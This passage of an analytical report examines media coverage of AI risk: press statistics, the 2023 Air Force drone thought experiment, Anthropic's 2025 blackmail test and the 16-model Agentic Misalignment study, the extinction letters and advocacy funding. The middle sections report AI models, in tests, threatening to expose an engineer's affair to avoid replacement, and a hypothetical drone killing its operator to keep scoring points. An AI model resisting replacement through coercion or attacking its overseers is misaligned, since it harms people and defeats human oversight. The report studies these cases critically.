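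More recent figures also suggest that environmental harm gets little attention. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets for January 2025 to June 2026. About 10 percent of stories mentioned AI and about 2 percent mentioned climate change, but only about 0.05 percent mentioned both. If the two subjects appeared independently, about 0.2 percent of stories (10 percent of 2 percent) would mention both, four times the share found. These figures do not cover all environmental reporting, because the search would miss stories about data centres' use of water or electricity that do not mention climate change.

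### AI news compared with other news

The social amplification framework has no standard for how much concern is too much. One limited standard is how the same newspapers cover other subjects. This comparison can show whether they treat AI differently, but not whether they worry too much about it.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, made this comparison for 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024, and 4,000 that came up in a search for AI but were mainly about something else, including false hits such as stories about the airline Air India. They then had two AI models assess the tone of every article and state its moral, or the lesson it implied.

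The morals of North American articles about AI stressed risk, scepticism, exploitation and greed, while those from elsewhere more often stressed progress and cooperation. Piper and Pearman estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But North American outlets were more negative than the rest about nearly everything, and their articles about other subjects had an estimated 41 percent chance of being negative.

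Piper and Pearman also found that cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from the other regions. The gap shrank to 5 points once they adjusted for tone. The adjusted figure is weaker evidence because an article that warns about AI usually sounds negative, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the caution they wanted to measure.

Tone also varies with who is speaking. An overview from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, described AI coverage as largely led by industry sources. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three leading US dailies, found a generally cautious tone, but a more positive one when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools.

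### From coverage to belief

Counts of press coverage do not measure public opinion. An article counts the same whether ten people or ten million read it, and the counts do not include surveys of readers. The study of the Wall Street Journal nonetheless treats the newspaper's growing share of articles on AI risk as evidence of "public attention".

Kim and Jung cite an analysis by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, which found that videos stressing the threat to society tended to draw more views and comments. Even if the available coverage is balanced, people who mostly choose the frightening items can end up with an alarming picture of AI.

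Comments and posts come closer to readers' opinions, but only those of the people who write them. Kim and Jung collected up to ten comments per article but averaged only 1.2, so most articles must have attracted few or none. They also chose the most-liked comments, which favoured opinions that appealed to other comment readers. Surveys reach people who never post. In *Balancing risks and benefits*, Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025) used surveys of about 1,000 people in 2018 and again in 2021 alongside 7.5 million Twitter posts, and reported constant concern about AI's risks.

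Even when coverage and public concern rise together, the coverage may not be the cause. If a company released a powerful chatbot, journalists and ordinary users might both write about their worries the next day, even if the users had read none of the coverage. Kim and Jung interpret sudden bursts of coverage as attempts by the press to set the agenda, but outlets would produce the same bursts by simply reporting each new product. Public concern can also influence coverage, since editors know what worries their readers. The same problem affects a comparison in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review that links differences in news framing to greater concern about AI in southern Europe than in northern Europe.

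Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because the researchers decide who reads what. The same review describes a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues in which framing AI as technological progress increased people's support for related policies, while framing it as a risk reduced it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, though it adds that they could still divert funding or regulators' attention. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

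A message about AI risk can change people's minds when researchers show it to them. Outside the laboratory, many people never see the message, and others see it alongside several that contradict it. Measuring how much real coverage changes beliefs would require surveying the same people repeatedly and recording what each person read between surveys.

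## Two simulations in the news: the drone of 2023 and the blackmail test of 2025

Counts of articles show which AI risks the press covers, but not how a warning's wording changes on its way to a headline. Two stories can be used to trace such changes because much of their early wording survives. In May 2023 a US Air Force officer described a scenario in which a drone killed its operator, and in May 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models had attempted blackmail during a test. No operator died and no real engineer received a threat, but posts and headlines often left that unclear.

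### The drone that attacked its operator

On May 23 and 24, 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on military aviation in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned the audience against relying too much on AI. He told a story about a drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator said no, it killed the operator. Its trainers then penalized it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

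Robinson and Bridgewater, two of the society's editors, covered the talk in three paragraphs of a long summary, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, published on May 26. They put the talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. They wrote that "one simulated test saw" the drone turn on its operator, and quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat."

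On June 2 the society added a note to the summary, which Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* reprints in full. In the note, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated".

By his own account, Hamilton described the hypothetical as a test when he spoke. The quotation is only as reliable as the editors' notes, but he did not dispute it, and "we were training it" presents the training as something that had happened. "One simulated test" was therefore a reasonable summary, though a call to Hamilton before publication might have caught the mistake.

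Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Air Force Times (2023), and suggested that someone had taken Hamilton's comments out of context. Two weeks later a spokesperson blamed "inaccurate reporting", according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn*. Neither explanation fits the quotation well. The surrounding sentences make the simulation sound more real, and reporters were repeating what the society had published. A news report reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) traced the confusion to the circulation of the society's blog post, but that circulation only spread a mistake that had already been made.

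### From a simulation to an incident

Few people noticed the summary for five days. On May 31, according to Sandboxx, social media users began posting screenshots of it, and many posts didn't mention that it described a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes one such tweet, which users shared hundreds of times: "The AI then started attacking the human operators." The tweet's text never mentioned a simulation, although the attached screenshot did. The next day the website of a radio station, 98.7 The River (2023), named a Twitter user as its source and wrote that "this incident" showed the importance of ethics in AI.

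News headlines were worded more carefully than the tweet. Channel 4 compared headlines from Vice, Insider and Fox News, and all three included the word "simulated" or "simulation". Vice at first had no quotation marks around "Kills", but its editors added them that evening to make clear that nobody had died.

Other reports made smaller changes. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* turned the single test into "several simulations". Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) covered the Air Force's denial but also reported that Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test", which presents him as an eyewitness. The writer may have misread the society's phrase "one simulated test saw".

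Because the source was wrong, repeating it accurately could not protect anyone from the error, but checking it could. Insider's reporters asked the Air Force, which denied the story. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that his first thought had been "what actually happened?" He explained that AI systems that learn from points often do surprising things, usually by taking instructions literally or finding a loophole. One program that was learning to play Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost. Turning against a human controller would take a higher level of understanding.

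The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* raised similar doubts in its original report, asking why the trainers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of making such an attack impossible. These were good questions, but the site published the story before it had answers.

Timing probably helped the story spread. Scharre thought that a year earlier it would have interested only a few people who follow military AI. By mid-2023 the public had been using ChatGPT for months, and experts were warning of human extinction.

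### What happened to the corrections

Vice made the first three corrections within eleven hours of each other. It added the quotation marks at 8:37 p.m. on June 1, the Air Force's denial at 12:55 a.m. on June 2 and Hamilton's admission at 7:30 a.m. According to Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), a Twitter user proposed this correction to one of the tweets later that day: "No system was trained, no simulation was run."

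Outlets differed in how much they changed their stories after the denial. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline and an update above the original story. The War Zone also changed its headline, but the article still begins with an officer who "says that a simulated test saw a drone attack its human controllers", and its web address still contains "went full Terminator". Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim* still has the first version of its headline in its web address. Tom's Hardware added the denial to the text but left the headline alone. *Skynet goes rogue*, from the Australian trade site Defence Connect, still had no correction in November 2026.

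Fact-checkers could also add confusion. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, examined an Instagram video posted on June 2, in which a commentator presented the story as true but mentioned simulations. Tuquero explains this properly, but the article's verdict rates as false the claim "that an AI-led drone killed its operator", so someone who read only the verdict would think the video had described a real death.

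It is unclear whether the corrections reached as many people as the first reports. According to Channel 4, Vice's story drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the corrections. Sandboxx reported, without giving figures, that people had largely ignored them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that retracting a story is "far, far harder" than publishing one, though he acknowledged that a number of retractions had appeared very quickly.

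However, Channel 4 notes that many outlets included the Air Force's denial when they first covered the story, so their readers got the claim and the denial together. An update on the same web page also reaches everyone who follows an old link, though not people who have already read the page or who saw only a screenshot. Figures for visits and shares before and after 7:30 a.m. on June 2 would help settle the question, at least for Vice.

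Even a correction that reached everyone would have left much of the warning intact. Hamilton withdrew the evidence but kept the conclusion, saying the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". Shanahan disagreed, saying the incident could not have happened as described. He complained that people who distrusted the military had moved from "it happened" to "it could have happened". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, argued that the thought experiment ought to increase public confidence, because it showed that the department was thinking about safety problems before even running a simulation.

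### Blackmail at a fictional company

Hamilton's audience had only a few quoted sentences to work from. Two years later, Anthropic published its warning in a system card of about 120 pages, released with its model Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and risks.

According to the card, Anthropic asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In 84 percent of runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values. It made the threat more often when the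 emails implied that the new system had different values.

The caveats are in the same section. The testers had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and did not think they reflected how Claude behaves in ordinary use. Overall, the company judged that the worrying behaviour it had found did not amount to a major new risk.

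Blackmail can be "rare" in real use despite the 84 percent rate in the test, because the test scenario was built to produce it. The rate in real use also depends on how often Claude ends up in such a situation. If one conversation in a million resembled the test, and Claude behaved as it did there, blackmail would occur in 84 of every 100 million conversations. The one in a million is invented, and nobody knows the true figure, so the 84 percent cannot be converted into a risk for the public.

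### Five headlines and the text below them

Five news stories differ much more in their headlines than in their text:

- In Fortune, Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, has no "test" or "fictional" in the headline. The summary below it has both: "a fictional test".
- Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) omits both words from the headline too, but the text describes a "scenario" with "fictional emails".
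- Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* mentions the "test scenario" and the "fictional company" only in the text.
- For eWeek, Shein (2025), in *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, saves "simulated blackmail" and "fictional scenario" for the text.
- IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* is the only one with "test" in the headline. The text has "a fictional workplace scenario".

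Anyone who read the articles could learn that the situation was invented. Quartz called the person having the affair a "fictional supervisor". But someone who saw only the Fortune headline in a news feed would reasonably have thought that a real engineer had an affair to hide.

The Ynetnews headline also changed the victim. In the test, Claude threatened an engineer connected with a made-up company, but the headline has it blackmailing "its creators", which sounds like Anthropic's own staff.

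Other findings in the system card were also reported without their conditions. The web address of a PC Gamer story, which probably preserves a headline, contains the claims that Claude resorted to blackmail "in 84 percent of rollouts" (test runs) and that an independent researcher found it "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier" model. The deception finding came from Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic thought that this version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions largely explained the result, and that later training had mostly fixed the problem.

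PC Gamer correctly reported that 84 percent was not the highest blackmail rate, so its writer had clearly used the system card. That detail makes the story more alarming. A writer who consults the original source can therefore add to readers' concern without distorting anything.

Anthropic had placed the model at Level 3 on its four-level risk scale, the first time it had given a model that rating. Axios explained that the rating was largely about the model's potential to help people make nuclear and biological weapons. Without that explanation, readers could easily have assumed that the blackmail was the reason.

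### Sixteen models, and the charge of contrivance

Within days of the release, Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch wrote on X that "It's not just Claude", IBTimes UK reported. The article then concluded that more capable models were more likely to put their own survival first. Lynch's remark was about how many models behave this way, not which do so most, so it does not support that conclusion.

In June Anthropic published the evidence in *Agentic Misalignment*, with Lynch as lead author. The paper describes tests of 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The testers gave each model a harmless business goal at a hypothetical company and let it send emails and read sensitive information. They then either threatened to replace the model or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against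 the company in at least some cases when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal, according to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, linked the follow-up to the "lot of media attention" the first result had attracted, and noted Anthropic's emphasis that the problem was not unique to its own models.

One criticism of all these tests is that they are contrived. The testers let the model find a secret, threatened its existence and removed the ethical alternatives, so blackmail may show only that a model can complete a story in the obvious way. Anthropic partly conceded this in the system card, writing that artificial details in Apollo's tests, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain, and that another of its own scenarios stretched "the limits of plausibility".

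Testing 16 models did not make the scenario less contrived, though it does count against the idea that one developer's training was to blame. A better reply to this criticism is that the test was meant to find dangerous behaviour before it caused harm, as a crash test does, and not to estimate how common it is. An artificial test can also show whether a new model behaves worse than an old one under the same conditions, and Claude Opus 4 did. In an online discussion of the follow-up, Lynch added that models might "eagerly take unethical actions in scenarios we haven't elicited yet". That possibility is a reason for more tests but is not evidence that the behaviour exists.

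Anthropic also said that it knew of no real-world case of this behaviour, in its own models or anyone else's. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the passage. OpenAI's agents have since broken into a real website, but that doesn't show that a model would blackmail anyone.

The reprinted passage is also dramatic enough that journalists hardly needed to embellish it. In it, Anthropic compares the models to a trusted colleague who suddenly turns against the company, and attributes their behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning".

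The blackmail result soon reached Congress, where Representative Neal Dunn brought it up at a House hearing on June 25. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* called it the "Claude-blackmailing-its-developers experiment". According to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, Dunn asked about a paper in which Claude had "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". The blogger's account makes clear that this was a test scenario, but not whether Dunn said so.

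Jack Clark of Anthropic was a witness, so members could question the source directly. In the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Dusty Johnson agreed that people may have become numb to headlines about AI's dangers, but suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". The witnesses had also discussed other topics, including competition with China, so his remark does not show that the blackmail test frightened the members.

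### Did the published document limit distortion?

The blackmail headlines were less careful than the drone headlines, even though the blackmail test had a full public document behind it. All three drone headlines that Channel 4 compared mentioned a simulation, while only one of the five blackmail headlines mentioned a test. Eight headlines are too few to support a general rule. A plausible reason for the difference is that dropping "test" from a story about blackmail seems less serious than dropping "simulated" from a story about a killing, which would report a death that never happened and lead readers to ask who died.

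The blackmail articles themselves were mostly faithful to their source. This fits the chain experiments, in which seeing the original documents reduced factual errors but had a much less clear effect on tone. But the early drone articles were also mostly faithful, even though their writers had only three paragraphs to work from.

The system card made the blackmail story easier to check than the drone story. A reader who doubted the Fortune headline could look up the fictional company, the 84 percent figure and the missing options in a few minutes. Full Fact could not find out where outside the military the drone thought experiment had come from. The War Zone wondered whether Air Force headquarters would know about an obscure test at the base where Hamilton worked, so for a while the Air Force's denial was also open to doubt.

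The document also made a formal correction less likely. Its original account of the blackmail test was accurate, so Anthropic had nothing to withdraw, and there was no official denial like the one that led Vice's editors to rewrite their headline overnight. A later version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), begins with a list of changes, including corrected numbers for a coding test, but none of the entries mentions blackmail. A headline that omits "test" is incomplete, but editors can defend it by pointing to the paragraph below.

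## Advocacy groups and the extinction warnings, 2023 to 2026

The drone and blackmail stories spread mostly through journalists and social media users, who passed on whatever caught their attention. Advocacy groups, by contrast, relay warnings with a goal in mind. They choose which hazard to stress, collect signatures from well-known people, test different wordings and bring the resulting message to legislators. In 2023 two American nonprofits published open letters about AI within ten weeks of each other, and by that autumn the leaders of Britain and the European Commission had quoted one of the letters in speeches.

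### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described the institute as "funded and advised by Elon Musk". Musk signed the letter, which eventually received more than 31,000 signatures.

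The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" raised four hazards as questions: whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilization. It did not use the word "extinction." Several of its proposed remedies, such as watermarks for AI-made content and liability for harm, would also help with problems that already existed in 2023.

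Press coverage left out much of this detail. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) named the two most famous signatories in the headline and described the pause as a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I." Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the institute did not want to stop all AI research or the use of existing products. The letter had already said so, but two months later STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* still described the request as a six-month pause "on AI development".

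Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own letter on April 17, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023). They disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements" but accepted the "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention". The original letter had mainly called for a pause. The members instead promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a global summit, which the institute's letter had not mentioned.

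The leading companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute still claimed that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That overstates the letter's role, since Twitter users had been discussing AI and extinction since 2014, but the members of the European Parliament did cite it as a reason for writing their own.

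### Twenty-two words

The second letter was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on May 30 that prominent scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The sentence did not ask for any policy. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message", and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and what to do about them. The center first showed it to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed too. More than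 350 people had signed by the day of release. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people who had voiced their worries only in private. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on an online forum, the center said it hoped to make extinction a more respectable subject to discuss.

The center itself was the first to change the message. The sentence is about priorities, but the center's press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk. Someone could sign the sentence because extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves attention, and still reject the headline.

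Other intermediaries made changes of their own:

- The press release credited the warning to "Top AI Scientists", while Roose's headline in the New York Times credited "Industry Leaders". Both kinds of people had signed, but a reader who distrusts companies might take the second headline less seriously.
- In the New Statesman, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, summed up the sentence as "We could all die".
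- Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, wrote that the signatories had described a "threat of mass extinction".
- A mailing list carried the statement under the subject line *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*. Nobody had signed those words.

Because the sentence was 22 words long, all four of them could print it in full, and their readers could compare it with the summary. The pause letter was too long to print in full.

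The sentence was so short that it also left out other risks from AI. A short preamble above it acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", and the press release called it crucial to deal with harms that people were already suffering. STV News reported Hendrycks' view that regulators could manage those harms as well. Roose quoted Hendrycks several times, but not on that point.

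### From the statement to the summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the sentence on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". A week earlier he had met the heads of the same three companies, and the government's account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The title of a forum post, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023), attributed the phrase to Sunak, and a commenter objected that the government had not quoted him as saying it.

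In June, when asked directly whether he believed AI posed an existential risk, Sunak talked about jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. He had already announced that Britain would host an AI summit in the autumn. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, recalled the experts' warning in her annual address and proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change (ANSA, 2023). A month later Sunak was pressing other governments to say at the summit that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023).

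Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the whole sentence a week before the summit, then immediately said that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of such risks. Cooke (2023), in *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, put the alarming half of his remarks in the headline and opening. The opening also attributes the phrase "global priority" to Sunak himself, although he was quoting the signatories.

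Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an international panel to report on the science. He also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". All of this was consistent with the sentence he had quoted. The center had gained a prime minister's endorsement of that sentence by not specifying what governments should do.

It is hard to say how much the statement changed. Sunak had met the company heads before it came out, and the members of the European Parliament had called in April for a summit. He used the statement in his speech to justify his plans, but he might have made the same plans without it.

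The Future of Life Institute has continued to ask for specific policies. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

### Advocacy money in government offices

Advocates can also influence legislators by paying for the staff who advise them. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the foundation's money. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety.

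The fellows' salaries came through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows might help write the rules for both. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from problems of bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought it would lead to a licensing system that only the biggest companies could handle.

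Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not send fellows to particular offices. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document which said that the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued "ideological diversity". A spokesperson for the foundation argued that rules for the most powerful models would cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions, and Young's office said its fellow did little work on AI. Other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress, and a 1970 law allows it.

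The article makes a good case that Open Philanthropy had bought access, but it doesn't identify any bill that a fellow changed. Its best example of persuasion involves RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from the foundation that year. A RAND researcher testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests that he was already frightened. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

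This story also changed as it spread. Politico called Horizon little known and quoted a critic who said the arrangement was "all kind of hidden", but it found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Fortune (2023) later wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government for help in pacing AI development, with organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. In October, The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* presented the letter as part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good in a data-driven way and often worries about AI. Its evidence against the two nonprofits is mainly a list of past jobs, donations and shared funders. That is evidence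 of a network, but it doesn't show that the employees were insincere. The nonprofits' support does show that a warning from people who build AI can also have an advocacy group behind it.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Raji's worry about lawmakers' attention was common in 2023. Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists critics' reasons for thinking that talk of doomsday suits the industry. They argued that it makes the products sound powerful, attracts investment, puts executives at the centre of the policy debate, and lets companies call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they sell.

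*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. For the argument to hold, the warnings would have to cause hype and investment, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. Companies also have their own reasons to attend to present harms, which can damage their brands.

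The last step, about attention, is the easiest to test on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big the impact would be.

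The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *present* harms, compared with the control group. The *p*-values are adjusted, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | *p* |
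|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven numbers are positive, including the only statistically significant one. If extinction warnings distracted people, the numbers should be negative. The one negative result, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just misses significance and may have been chance, since the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

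The paper's title is a little stronger than this evidence. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction, which leaves room for a small effect. A writer who takes extinction seriously was less careful in the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The post also quotes Hoes, who called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" in a summary on social media, a phrase that could put off some of the people the finding might reassure.

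The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect a reader's worries, but much of the dispute is about institutions. Participants could rate every harm highly, but a Senate committee has limited days for hearings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights, told Politico that Congress might give AI "one shot" and then stop paying attention. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could study both kinds of risk at once. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

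Allaham and colleagues found far more articles about societal harms than about existential risk, so news coverage gives little sign that extinction warnings crowd out attention to other harms. A better test for legislatures would be to count hearings, bills and research grants on each kind of harm before and after a prominent extinction warning.

### The Seismic test: jobs and children

Even if extinction warnings do not distract people, they may fail to move them, and interest groups on both sides have started to choose their subjects with this in mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the industry-backed group Leading the Future had raised $50 million by February 2026 to elect candidates who favour light regulation, and that its advertisements would discuss the economy and immigration, if necessary without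 mentioning AI. Anthropic pledged $20 million to a rival group that wants stricter oversight. The FrameWorks Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to communicating about AI, presents social bias as the technology's real risk and recommends using specific examples.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tried to find which warnings would get people to act. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and they say they want public pressure for regulation. They thought the 2023 letters had won attention without building a movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the one-sentence statement came out, but even then were very low compared with searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's death.

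A survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the best and the worst at making them want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person therefore saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message chosen as best and as worst equally often would score zero.

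Of the six message themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk had the lowest average. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is wrong.

Because people had to pick a worst message each time, the test ranks the messages but cannot show that extinction messages have no effect. Even the weakest of the 18 might persuade many people, or the strongest only a few. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The test also didn't ask people to act on a message, such as by signing something. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about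 jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem with politics.

A small study by a volunteer also suggests that a low rank does not mean a warning has no effect. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risks, and 79 percent said the text had made them more concerned. Twenty participants were friends and relatives, there was no control group, and asking people whether a text has just changed their mind encourages them to say yes. The result is weak evidence, but it is compatible with Seismic's ranking.

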